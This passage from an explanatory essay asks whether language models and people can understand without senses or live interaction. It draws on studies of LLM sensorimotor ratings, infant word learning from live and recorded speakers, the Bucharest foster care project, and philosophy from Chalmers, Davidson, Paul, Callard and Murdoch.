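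| PaLM (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models that had also learned from images did better than their text-only predecessors, and Xu and colleagues examined whether the images were responsible. If they were, the improvement should be largest on features connected with sight. In people's ratings, how easily something can be imagined correlates strongly with how much it is experienced by sight (0.69), while taste does not (0.01). The strength of a feature's correlation with visual experience explained about 70% of the variation across features in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. In the preprint, GPT-4's correlation with people rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight itself, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for ease of imagining. For Google's pair, the connection with sight explained only about 26% of the variation in improvement.

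The pattern across features makes it plausible that training on images helped, but OpenAI and Google also changed much else between models and published few details. Gemini had also learned from images but did not match individual people on any sensory feature, so images alone were evidently not enough.

Later work makes low ratings harder to interpret. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) began with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, slightly worse than random. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. The correlation between how similar words were in the model's ratings and how similar they were in people's ratings rose from 0.19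 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet also improved the results for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

A model cannot acquire a sense of smell from a few thousand numbers, so much of the information needed for the ratings must already have been in the model. The training either made that information available or taught the model how people use the scale. Either way, the model's poor original ratings did not directly measure what it lacked. The improvement was also narrow. When Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on questions and answers about sensory features, its ratings hardly improved.

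Language can supply a fact about experience without giving it the prominence that experience would. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list whatever properties an abstract word brings to mind. People's lists include sensations, feelings and social situations. The properties that 21 models listed had a correlation of at most 0.37 with people's, while the corresponding figure for people was above 0.9. The models did better when asked for explicit ratings, and the paper also reports features inside Google's Gemma models that respond to bodily and social aspects of meaning. In this, the models are a little like the blind participants who could name the colour of a fruit but did not sort by it.

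The rating instructions for one feature asked how exciting "human beings think each word is". This is a question about other people's opinions, so a model can answer it well without finding anything exciting. A poor match with the ratings also does not always show poor understanding, because the standard is the average rater, who can see and hear. A blind botanist would presumably disagree with that average about how much one experiences a flower by looking at it, even though she would know more about flowers than most of the raters.

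### What an object can be used for

Affordances are the actions that an object permits, given the user's body. They seem to test practical understanding better than ratings do, because some uses are too unusual to have been written about. In 2000, Glenberg and his colleague David Robertson described a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with leaves in one version of the story and with water in another. People see at once that only the leaves would work. A computer model of that time, which represented words by the contexts they occur in, could not tell which version made sense.

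In The Conversation, Glenberg and a co-author describe a later test in which researchers gave GPT-3 the same scenarios and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible endings. It did better than the older model but significantly worse than people. It ranked a stone above a paper map for fanning barbecue coals, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun above a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. GPT-4 later answered all three questions correctly, but the researchers could not repeat the full test because they had no access to GPT-4's probabilities at the time.

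They suggest that GPT-4 may have seen the answers, or that its size or its training on images helped. They also found a question it got wrong. Asked whether a cup or a light bulb would hold water better with the bottom cut off, GPT-4 chose the cup. A cup without a bottom is a tube, while a light bulb cut open at one end is still closed at the other and would hold water with the open end up.

Glenberg and his co-author conclude that a system without arms and hands cannot work out affordances and can only "fake them" if it has read something similar. It is hard to see what could count against this, since any failure can be attributed to the lack of a body and any success to having read something similar. The claim is also too strong for people, because someone born without hands can presumably tell that a map would fan a fire and a stone would not, even if she has never done it. A fairer test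 would use new combinations of objects and change one physical property at a time, such as stiffness or weight, to see whether the answers change when they should. Three questions and one puzzle are not enough to establish what GPT-4 understood in 2023, and they don't show what the much stronger models of 2026 understand.

### Why blind people are an imperfect comparison

Even if people born blind can understand colour through language, it doesn't follow that a language model can understand everything that way, because a blind person has other senses. She knows what it is like to reach up to something taller than herself, and she has felt fur, which helps her understand what a bear is like. She can feel texture and shape, so some of her knowledge of how things look may come from her hands. Colour provides the strongest evidence that people can learn from language, because it has no equivalent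 in touch or hearing. But even to understand colour, she could build on her experience of other properties that she can perceive only from close by or only in some conditions.

The studies of blindness and missing limbs each examine people who lack one source of experience but have the others. They show that no single one of these sources is necessary for the knowledge tested, but this doesn't mean a person could acquire that knowledge with none of them.

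She can also learn from other people. If she wants to know what colour a fox is, she can ask, and she can notice when her answer surprises someone. Bedny remarks in Medical Xpress (2019) that city dwellers, sighted or blind, have no practical need to know about lions and elephants. They learn about them because the people around them find such animals fascinating. A text-only model learned from a record of such conversations without taking part in them, and the record omits much of what the speakers could take for granted.

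The comparison also favors the model in the amount of language it learned from. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, and a blind adult has encountered a tiny fraction of that. So if a model gives the same answers as a blind person, this shows that a vast amount of text contains the information. The model may still have learned it differently than she did, and the amount of language a human could hear might not be enough without her other senses.

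### Chalmers on thought without senses

No experiment can study a person without any senses at all. The philosopher David Chalmers knows of no such case and thinks it very likely that a human being in that condition would never develop the ability to think. He therefore accepts the developmental claim for people as they are. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the constitutive claim that nothing could think without ever having been able to sense. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, so he is also arguing against the view that all thought depends on having a body. His argument runs as follows:

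1. We can conceive of a being that has never had senses or mental images and that thinks. It might judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible unless we have a specific reason to believe otherwise.
3. The existing theories of thought give us no such reason.
4. So a being without senses could think.

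Chalmers considers theories that tie thought to sensory representations, to the thinker's surroundings, to tools, to the body and to action. Each theory has a weak version, in which some thoughts are tied in this way, and a strong version, in which all thoughts are. He finds the weak versions plausible, since it is hard to see how someone could have the full concept of red without ever seeing it. Only the strong versions would rule out a thinker without senses, and he thinks the evidence for them is poor, especially for mathematics. Even Barsalou, whose simulation theory ties human concepts closely to the senses, allows that AI systems might have concepts that are not tied to any sense.

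Chalmers accepts that a being without senses would have a very limited mental life. It would not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "dancing", and it could not think about Barack Obama or water, because nothing would connect it to them. It could still form abstract hypotheses about the outside world, such as that certain quantities exist and are related by certain laws. Chalmers then adds the ability to take in and produce language, which brings the being closer to a language model. After reading that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it could think about Obama, much as we think about people we know only from newspapers. Its grasp of "red" would remain partial. Chalmers concludes that language models' lack of senses does not show that they don't think, though he doesn't argue that they do.

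One objection to the argument is that thinking may have a hidden nature. Scientists might discover that everything we now call thinking depends on an underlying process that requires senses, in which case the being we imagined was never thinking. Chalmers replies that a being that met all our ordinary criteria for thinking would be on a par with a thinker, whatever we called it. This is a fair reply if the question is how to regard a machine that reasons well, but it assumes that the being's inner states are about something, which people who raise the grounding problem doubt.

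In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for Bertrand Russell that makes this doubt more precise. Suppose the being believes only that three things exist and that some relation connects the first to the second and the second to the third. Any world with three things makes this belief true, because we can always define a relation that holds between exactly those pairs. More complicated structures have the same problem. If the being's beliefs about the outside world are purely structural, they specify almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

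Chalmers can answer that the being also has the concepts of cause and law. It believes that a real causal relation connects the things, and an arbitrary list of pairs is not a causal relation. But then something has to make its concept of cause refer to causation. Goddu and colleagues would say that people get this concept from acting and seeing what happens. Chalmers holds that abstract concepts get their content largely from their role in reasoning. If that role consists only of links to other concepts, it is one more structure, and Newman's difficulty applies to it too. Chalmers would need to explain what else gives the concept its content, or why the concept's role in reasoning avoids the difficulty.

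The objection is much weaker against the being's arithmetic, since arithmetic may well be only about structure. It is also weaker against a being that reads. The word "cause" in its input comes from people who push things and see them fall. If words can stay connected to the world even when the reader has no senses, the being does not have to establish that connection by reasoning alone.

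## What live interaction contributes to learning

A child also gets most of her words from other people, but usually while they are looking at the same things. Suppose a father says "kettle" in a kitchen with four objects that his daughter can't yet name. The word alone doesn't tell her which one he means. If he looks at the object he is naming 70% of the time, and at each of the others 10% of the time, there is a 0.7 probability that the object he is looking at is the kettle. If he says "kettle" again while looking at the same object, the probability rises to 0.94. This calculation treats his two glances as independent evidence, like matching reports from two independent witnesses.

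Infants can direct an adult's attention from about nine months, according to *Mutual Sensitivity Between Caregivers Predicts Infant Affective State During Video Chat*, and children who spend longer looking at objects together with a caregiver tend to have better language skills later. *Parent–Child Joint Behaviors in Novel Object Play Create High Quality Data* (2024) cites evidence that parents change how they talk depending on what their child already knows, which makes it easier for the child to work out what a new word refers to.

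The timing of a response affects learning even before infants say their first words. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which some mothers responded to their nine-month-olds' babbling immediately, while others responded at times unrelated to the babbling. Only the infants who got immediate responses began to use the sound patterns they heard.

Correction comes later and is mostly about facts. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents usually let bad grammar pass but objected to false statements. When one girl said "He a girl" about her mother, the mother approved because the statement was true. Another mother objected to a grammatical remark about a farmhouse because the building was a lighthouse. Next-token training, by contrast, corrects a model only by comparing its predictions with the text.

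### Learning Mandarin sounds from people and from recordings

Between 6 and 12 months, infants become much worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language does not use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a few hours with a foreign speaker could reverse this. They randomly assigned 32 nine-month-old American infants from English-only homes to hear either Mandarin or English, with 16 in each group. Each infant had 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, in which native speakers read from children's books and played with toys. The speakers often made eye contact with the infants and called them by name.

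The test used two Mandarin consonants that English speakers find hard to tell apart. A loudspeaker repeated one of them, and whenever it switched to the other, a mechanical toy started moving, such as a bear beating a drum. Infants who could hear the switch learned to turn their heads towards the toy before it moved. Each infant's score was the average of two percentages, how often she turned when the sound switched and how often she did not turn when it stayed the same, so guessing would give 50%.

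Twenty-one infants completed the study. Those who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and those who had heard English scored 56.7%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Infants tested up to 12 days after the last session did no worse than those tested sooner.

In a second experiment, another 32 infants had the same number of sessions with recordings of the same speakers, either on DVD or as sound only. Neither group did better than the infants who had heard English, although the recordings contained about 50,000 syllables of Mandarin, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions.

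This is good evidence that a person in the room helped these infants learn, but it concerns the sounds of words, not their meanings. The infants also paid less attention to the recordings. Observers rated their attention on a five-point scale at about 3.5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with the DVD and 1.5 with sound alone. Attention may not be the whole explanation, since the DVD group paid much more attention than the sound-only group but learned no more. The live and recorded groups were also in separate experiments, so Kuhl and colleagues did not randomly assign infants between them.

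They suggest that a live speaker motivates infants and also gives them information by looking at the toys and pictures she is talking about. But unlike a DVD, a live speaker is both physically present and able to respond to the infant.

### Separating presence from responsiveness

Video calls let a person respond to a child without being in the room. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013), in *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, taught invented verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. According to *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, an experimenter performed an unfamiliar action and said, for example, "I'm meeping this toy", either in person, in a video call or in a recording of her call with another child. The toddlers then saw two films side by side, one of which showed the action, and heard a voice ask where "meeping" was. They learned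 the verbs in person and from the video call, but not from the recording.

Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) got a different result with a harder task in *Let's Chat*. A researcher put one new object into an opaque bucket and another into a transparent bin. She looked into the bucket, for instance, and said "I see a modi!", so a child who linked the word to the visible object would learn it wrongly. Later a different researcher, who did not know which object was the modi, held out both and asked for the modi four times. The table shows the average number of correct choices for each group of 22 children. Guessing would give 2, and an asterisk marks scores reliably above that.

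| Who named the object | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive person in the room | 2.64* | 3.09* |
| Unresponsive person in the room | 1.95 | 2.95* |
| Responsive person on video | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Unresponsive person on video | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The older toddlers learned from a person in the room who ignored their reactions, but not reliably from a person on a screen who used their names and waited for their attention. The younger toddlers scored above chance only with a responsive person in the room, though the differences between their four groups were not significant. Because the groups were small, the older toddlers' score of 2.55 with responsive video could reflect some learning. Attention was high in every group and did not predict who learned the word.

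Troseth and colleagues give several possible reasons for the two experiments' different results. Roseberry's toddlers played with the experimenter on the screen before the lesson, and they heard each verb 12 times. They also learned the verbs and took the test on a screen, while the children looking for the modi had to connect a flat image with a solid object.

The preparation may be especially important. In an earlier experiment, 24-month-olds talked for five minutes with a woman on a screen, who chatted with their parents about the family pet and told the children to look for a sticker under their chairs. They then followed her directions to find a hidden object about as well as if she had been in the room. Without this preparation, children of that age follow directions from a person in the room about three times as often as directions from a television. Toddlers may therefore need to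 learn that what happens on a screen can be about their own surroundings. By preschool age they seem to need less help, since *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found no advantage for a live reader.

When the *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* experiments came out, a University of Washington announcement quoted Kuhl as saying that infants can learn foreign sounds "only if the language is produced by a human". Her own paper gave reason for caution, noting that young zebra finches normally need to interact with an adult bird to learn its song but also learn from recordings they play to themselves by pressing a key.

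Machines can teach children words in a similar way. In *Communicative cues in the absence of a human interaction partner* (Tsuji, Jincho and colleagues, 2020), 36 Japanese 12-month-olds watched a virtual character on a screen. They learned the names of objects better when the character responded to where they looked and indicated the object it was naming. In *Toddlers’ word learning* (Kirkorian, Choi and Pempek, 2016), the youngest of 116 two-year-olds learned a word from a video if they had to touch the named object on the screen to continue, but not if they could touch the screen anywhere. Slightly older children could learn by just watching, and having to touch the object seemed to disrupt their learning. *Touchscreens for Whom?* describes the evidence on interactive media as mixed. Responsiveness seems to help young children largely by directing their attention to the right thing at the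 right moment, which doesn't always require a human.

In the most recent comparison, *Can Infants Perceive and Learn New Information from Extended Reality?* (2026), Liu, Condie and colleagues taught 144 Australian infants the names of two puppets. The names were the same syllable in two Mandarin tones, one that rises and one that dips and then rises. The teacher was in the room, or appeared life-size on the wall in a live projection or a recording. Among infants aged 18 to 24 months, those who heard the dipping name looked at the correct puppet 60% of the time after live teaching, 57% after the live projection and 63% after the recording. Infants aged 6 to 12 months showed no reliable learning in any condition.

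But when the older infants heard the rising name, they looked at the correct puppet only 42 to 45% of the time. This is roughly what would happen if they preferred the puppet with the dipping name, whichever name they heard. The infants would then have learned something about the puppets, but not which name went with which puppet. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Myers and colleagues in which children aged two to three learned more words in person than on a screen, even though the partner appeared the same size in both.

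### The Bucharest foster care study

All these experiments last a few weeks at most, and the children in them go home to families. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied what happens when responsive care is scarce from the start. In 2000 and 2001, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues enrolled 136 children, aged about 6 to 31 months, living in Romanian institutions. Staff there worked rotating shifts and each looked after many children. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited, trained and paid foster parents. They placed a randomly chosen half of the children with these foster parents, and the other half received the usual care.

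In 2007 they reported the children's average IQ at four and a half years. It was 81 in the foster care group, 73 in the usual care group, and 109 among children from the same city who had never lived in an institution. Children who moved to a family before age two generally did better than those who moved later. The researchers compared the children by original assignment even though some later left the institutions, so the eight-point difference probably underestimates what a family contributed.

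Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the gain to foster care, but it cannot show which part of foster care was responsible, because several things changed at once. A child who left an institution gained a lasting relationship with one or two adults, but also more conversation, more toys, more freedom to move around, a different diet and a quieter place to sleep. The finding about age is weaker still, because the age at which children left was not randomly assigned.

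A study of orphanages in St Petersburg, published in 2008, came closer to isolating the effect of relationships, because the food and medical care there were already adequate. In one orphanage, the researchers trained staff to respond more warmly and reorganised the groups so that each child saw fewer, more familiar adults. The children's development improved substantially more than that of children in an orphanage that changed nothing. But the researchers did not assign individual children at random, and warmer caregivers probably also talked to the children more.

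These studies support the claim that children's thinking suffers without steady, individual care, but not the claim that understanding is impossible without relationships. The children who stayed in the institutions could talk and solve problems, although they were behind their peers.

### Davidson's triangle

Davidson gave other people a more fundamental role. In his answer to the sceptic, what a belief is about depends on its cause, but every belief has many causes. When a child says "dog" as a dog walks past, the causes include the dog, the light it reflects, the pattern on her retinas and the activity in her optic nerves. Something has to determine that her word refers to the dog and not to the pattern on her retinas.

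In essays from 1982 onwards, Davidson argued that a second person helps settle which cause a child's response is about. Suppose a child and her father both respond to dogs, and he also responds to her responses. If we trace the causes of each reaction back past their separate retinas, the two lines meet at the dog. Davidson called this triangulation, and he thought it also makes error possible. If the child says "dog" when she sees a fox, her father does not react as he does to dogs, and the mismatch gives her a way to distinguish what seems the same from what is the same. Davidson considered triangulation necessary for thought but not sufficient, because animals that hunt together also triangulate. He thought that having beliefs also required language.

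The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that a single animal's perception already picks out distant causes. A kitten that treats an approaching box as one box of constant size, even as its image on the retina grows, is responding to the box and not to the image. By walking, it can view the box from two positions without a partner. Davidson could reply that the kitten has no idea that it might be wrong. But a second person does not guarantee a correct standard either. If the father also calls foxes dogs, his agreement reinforces his daughter's mistake. The triangle also leaves open what she means by "dog", because the object they both respond to is a dog, an animal and something furry.

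What a model lacks on Davidson's account depends on the conversation. If a woman types that her kettle is leaking, she is responding to the kettle and the model is responding to her sentence, so it has no independent access to the kettle. If she sends a photograph, it does, although she chose what to photograph. If they are repairing a computer program and the model can run it, both respond to the same failed test and to each other's suggestions about it. If they discuss Napoleon, both have access to him only through what other people wrote or made, as do two historians.

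Davidson could say that the historians triangulated on dogs and kettles as children and built the rest of their language on that. The model would then be missing this early history, rather than anything in the present conversation, and it would matter whether the shared practices of the people who wrote its training text can make up for it. Correction also has a less lasting effect on a model than on a child. A child who learns that the animal was a fox will usually call the next one a fox. A model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but its parameters normally stay the same unless developers later train it on such exchanges.

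Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no such improvement would be enough. In his view, only the human in a conversation with a model enforces standards of correctness and is responsible for the consequences, and the model's words count only if a person takes them up. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. According to Fenoglio, even a model that accurately reports its own errors has no such commitment, because commitment is a position within a practice, not an ability that a test could detect.

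This is too simple as a description of conversations. Models often correct users' arithmetic, and a user who made a mistake was wrong whether or not she accepts the correction. The view is more plausible as an account of responsibility, since we hold the company or the user responsible for a model's bad advice. But someone can understand what she says without being responsible for it. Nobody holds a two-year-old to what she says about foxes, yet her parents treat her as a speaker long before she can answer for her claims. Fenoglio considers it a secondary question whether models understand, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position it now lacks.

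### Meaning that comes from the interaction

In Davidson's triangle, each creature responds to the world on its own, and comparing their responses determines what those responses are about. The enactivists Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2007 that an interaction can also develop a pattern of its own that changes how both people make sense of things. They call this participatory sense-making. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Neither wants to continue, but each correction puts them in each other's way again, so the interaction briefly controls what they both do.

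An experiment by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart, published in 2009, shows how such a pattern can solve a problem. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a shared line on a computer. They felt a touch on the finger when their cursor met the other person's cursor, a fixed object, or a decoy that copied the other person's movements at a set distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person, and about two-thirds of their clicks were correct. Yet on any single contact, they were about as likely to click for the decoy as for the person. They succeeded because both people turned back when they felt a touch, so their cursors kept meeting. When one person touched the decoy, the other person didn't feel it, so the decoy kept moving instead of turning back.

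The experiment shows that an interaction can produce a correct result that neither person's judgment explains. It does not settle whether the interaction is part of their understanding or only a cause of it. Each person still had to feel the touches and turn back, so a critic can say that whatever understanding there was belonged to the two individuals.

A conversation with a model has some of the same structure. Each message depends on the one before, and a user and a model editing a poem can end up calling one draft "the cold version", a phrase that had no such meaning when they began. But a written exchange lacks the continuous adjustment that kept the two cursors together. The model produces nothing until the user sends a message, and it does not detect her hesitation. Voice systems that allow interruptions reduce this difference. De Jaegher and Di Paolo would still object that a real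 interaction requires two autonomous beings, each with something to maintain. That objection relies again on the enactivist premise about living things, for which the corridor and the cursors provide no new support.

Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov argue in *Semi-Participants* that a full participant in a practice helps to create, negotiate and repair its norms, while a language model only reproduces the linguistic traces of that activity. They call the model a "semi-participant". It can evaluate and improve its answers, but only by standards that people have set. A full participant can also revise the standards. Someone teaching a child to boil water, for instance, may change the safety rules as the child grows.

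The distinction is useful, but it does not fully separate people from models. A new employee follows norms she had no part in making, and a toddler has little say in what "boil" means. Both understand a good deal before they can change anything. A model can also suggest a better rule during a conversation, though people decide whether to adopt it. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov say participation comes in degrees and think that models may move towards fuller participation, so their claim is about current systems, not about what understanding requires.

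### Learning words from one child's camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested directly whether a network could learn the meanings of words without taking part in any interaction. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking life. Their network turned each frame into a vector, and did the same with a transcript of what people said at that moment. Training made vectors from the same moment more similar than vectors from different moments:

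loss = −log [exp(*s*(match)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*(*j*)/*τ*)]

Here *s* is the similarity between an utterance and a frame, the sum runs over all frames in a batch, and *τ* controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is 1.39 if the matching frame has a quarter of the total, and falls to 0.69 if an adjustment raises that share to half.

Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the boy's life, one of which showed the right object. Over 22 words it chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances did little better than guessing, so the original must have learned from which frames and utterances occurred together. The original network did much worse with photographs of unfamiliar examples on a plain background, choosing correctly about 35% of the time.

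In 2025, Xueyi Ke and colleagues found units inside the same network that respond to kinds of objects whose names it had never learned, so part of its visual knowledge did not come from language. Also in 2025, Alvin Tan and colleagues used another model to measure how well the words in a larger collection of children's recordings matched the scene. Clear matches, such as someone saying "ball" when a ball was in view, were much rarer than in the captioned photographs that developers normally use. A child who can follow a speaker's gaze would have more information than the pairing of words and frames provides.

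The network's task was also narrower than a child's. Human transcribers had already divided the speech into words. Single frames show a ball well, but they hardly show the difference between "throw" and "catch" and help little with "gone", "mine" or "tomorrow". The task also didn't include using words to ask for things or noticing when someone had misunderstood. The network's success is therefore evidence that some words can be connected to visible things without interaction, but it doesn't show that children can learn to talk without it.

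The recordings also contained a great deal of interaction. The boy turned towards things that interested him, and his parents often named them, so the camera tended to show an object as it was being named. The network was much like the toddlers in Roseberry's experiment who watched a recording of a call with another child, but it learned some nouns, while they did not learn the verbs. One likely reason is that a network processes every frame during training, while a toddler can decide that a recording has nothing to do with her. A fairer test of what interaction adds would train one copy of the network on video of the parents responding to the child, and another on an equal amount of video from the same home of the parents talking to each other.

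## How relationships change what a person can understand

Some philosophers hold that a person can understand certain things only after a relationship has changed what she has felt, what she cares about or how she sees someone. This is a stronger claim than that people learn from one another, as a child can learn the word "kettle" from her father without changing much herself. Their main examples are having a child, which acquaints a person with a new experience, studying under a teacher, which gives her a new value, and revising a harsh opinion of a relative, which gives her a more accurate view of that relative.

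### Having a child

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned all the physics of colour there. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) relies only on the more modest claim that some things can be learned by experiencing them but not by reading about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats her example of the durian fruit. A friend can tell you that it smells like dead rats, but you still won't know what it tastes like or whether you will enjoy it.

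A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, shows a person what the experience is like and changes her core preferences or goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a first taste of Vegemite probably has only the first effect. Having a child is Paul's standard example of both, and the change in preferences adds a difficulty that Mary does not face. A woman deciding whether to have a child cannot accurately imagine the outcome. If she has one, she will also judge the outcome by preferences she did not have when she chose.

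The comparison between seeing red and having a child is open to question, because many experiences resemble parenthood, while nothing in Mary's room resembles red. Elizabeth Harman points out that some people have helped to raise a much younger brother or sister. Nate Sharadin adds that most adults already know what it is like to lose sleep and money, as parents do. According to *Expecting the Unexpected*, such similarities give people partial knowledge of a new experience, which is often enough for them to estimate how much they would want it. Paul replied to Harman that someone who has raised a sibling may already have been through the transformation. This reply is consistent, but it means that parenthood is transformative only for some people.

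Other people's reports also help, within limits. Sarah Moss gives the example of a woman who hears that half of all mothers found childbirth miraculous. If only a tenth of those who declined an epidural said so, and she plans to decline one, the general figure does not apply to her. She may also not know which other differences between mothers matter. Nomy Arpaly blames failures to learn from such reports on poor imagination combined with overconfidence. A depressed woman's family may refuse to believe her account because they think they can already imagine how she feels, even though they could learn a good deal from it.

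A new parent becomes acquainted with an experience and gains some abilities from it. She can recognise the feeling when it returns, imagine it in new situations, and see at once why her sister left a dinner to check on a sleeping baby. She does not learn how much babies sleep or what a rash means just by having the experience, and a children's nurse without children may understand infants far better than she does. The constitutive claim is plausible for the experience itself, since fully knowing what it is like may require having had it, but not for parenthood as a subject.

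### Learning to care about music

Paul allows that love changes people slowly, though her examples can suggest that people change all at once. She says no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after decades with someone, a person may have an outlook and plans she could not have imagined at the start. Agnes Callard makes gradual change central in *Aspiration* (2018). In a review of the book, Thomason explains that future parents spend time with children, fantasise and read, and that the decision is one event in a longer process.

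Callard's best-known example is a student who takes a music course because she wants to love classical music for its own sake. She does not love it yet, so she may promise herself a treat for staying awake through a symphony. A classmate who only wants an easy grade may do the same, but the aspiring student would give up the treats if they stopped bringing her closer to valuing the music. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", because she acts for the sake of a value she knows she only partly grasps.

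The student cannot yet tell which passages deserve attention, so she relies on a teacher who can. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes Callard's remark that aspirants are "characteristically needy people", because they can see that their own ideas of what is valuable fall short.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of the book, objects that aspirants, as Callard describes them, have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. The objection seems fair for most music students, who sign up because they already enjoy some music. A teacher would then extend an existing pleasure instead of helping to create a value from almost nothing. But the student would still depend on the teacher to learn what else there is to enjoy.

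By the end of the course, she values music that used to bore her and hears more in it, such as a theme that returns in a minor key. Anyone with the score can check whether the theme returns where she hears it, but her devotion is harder to assess, because people also become devoted to things that do not deserve it.

### The mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch's example concerns how accurately one person sees another. A mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, noisy, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, but always behaves perfectly towards her. M admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Over time she comes to see D as spontaneous and "delightfully youthful". Murdoch supposes that D has moved away or died, so that the change must be in M's mind and not in D's conduct or in how M treats her.

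*The Case of M and D in Context* (Jamieson, 2020) emphasises that M learns something about D without any new information. She has the same memories but describes them with words that fit better. Murdoch thinks people can keep improving their grasp of such words. A child might learn "love" from the nursery rhyme about the lamb that followed Mary to school. By forty, she knows that if a former boyfriend followed Mary everywhere, it would be obsession rather than love.

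The philosopher Stanley Cavell doubted that the example shows anything so general. He thought M had overcome her snobbery in one case without coming to see herself or her possibilities differently. Jamieson replies that M has to admit her usual concepts may be inadequate, and that this humility is itself a change in her outlook. If M now distinguishes informality from rudeness, she should also judge other people better.

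M's new view of D may be more accurate than her old one, or only kinder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* notes that Murdoch imagines the new view as true while recognising that it need not be. The example therefore shows that someone could learn about a person through careful attention, but not how often this succeeds. M also has only her memories to work from, and D cannot correct her.

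The two descriptions imply different behavior on occasions M has not seen. If D is spontaneous, she is probably just as informal with people she wants to impress, and sorry when she finds she has hurt someone. If she is rude, she may be charming to her employer and indifferent to a waiter. D's friends would know which description fits, so even a change that took place entirely in M's thoughts has consequences that somebody else could check.

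### Roles and self-cultivation

M changes by private reflection, whereas in the Confucian tradition people change mainly through shared practice. In *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"*, Travagnin (2026) notes that Confucius considered the arts essential to moral growth, and that Confucians, like Christians, see human beings as fundamentally relational. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, people improve themselves through ritual, music, study and proper conduct towards parents, rulers and friends. Confucius says he set his heart on learning at fifteen but could not follow his desires without doing wrong until he was seventy.

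His followers disagreed about what this process does. Mencius thought that everyone has the beginnings of compassion and that good conditions help them grow. Xunzi compared people to warped wood that must be steamed and pressed straight, and thought teachers and ritual did the straightening. Xunzi's view is closer to Paul's, because the person gains new desires. On Mencius's view, she comes to act more fully on feelings she already had.

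Vervaeke's participatory knowing also comes from taking on a role. But he describes it as a fit between a person and a place, and a person can fit a bad place well. Confucian roles include standards for performing them. When Confucius said that good government requires fathers to be fathers and sons to be sons, he meant that a man can have children and still fail at being a father. These standards come from the tradition, however, so using them to judge how well someone performs a role doesn't test whether the tradition is right about that role.

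Vervaeke accepts that fitting in can go wrong, because the habit of ignoring what seems irrelevant also lets people deceive themselves. His remedy is a set of practices, supported by a community and a shared worldview, but a cult can offer all of these too.

### When relationships mislead

Amanda van Eck Duymaer van Twist studied how people join and leave minority religions for nearly two decades. Her article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes how a newcomer meets an impressive leader surrounded by interesting people and receives a lot of personal attention, often called "love-bombing". A religious experience around this time is likely to convince the newcomer that she has found the truth, so joining can look like a rational choice to her.

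Such a convert may gain everything the philosophers describe. She has an experience she could not have imagined, cares about new things and sees her family differently. An abusive relationship can do much the same. A woman whose partner keeps telling her that her friends despise her may start to hear contempt in remarks she used to find harmless, and she will feel that she is seeing more clearly. If such changes count as grounding merely because they are deep, grounding has little to do with truth.

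Nor can we simply ask people who have changed whether they now understand more. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul (2021) illustrates the problem with a version of Ulysses and the Sirens in which the song wrecks no ships but permanently changes everyone who hears it. Those who have heard it say it revealed a profound truth, while those who haven't think it damaged the hearers' minds. Ulysses cannot settle the question by imagining the song, because imagining it accurately would change him too. Paul argues that if he listens and then approves of the result, his approval is not independent of the change. If he would have approved whether the song revealed a truth or damaged his mind, his approval is not evidence for either.

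The same caution applies to people who leave. Van Eck Duymaer van Twist (2017) writes in *How beliefs may come and go* that former members often reinterpret their past, and that stories of mind control are much more common than actual cases of coercive control. A former member's outlook changed on joining and again on leaving, and the later outlook needs checking as much as the earlier one.

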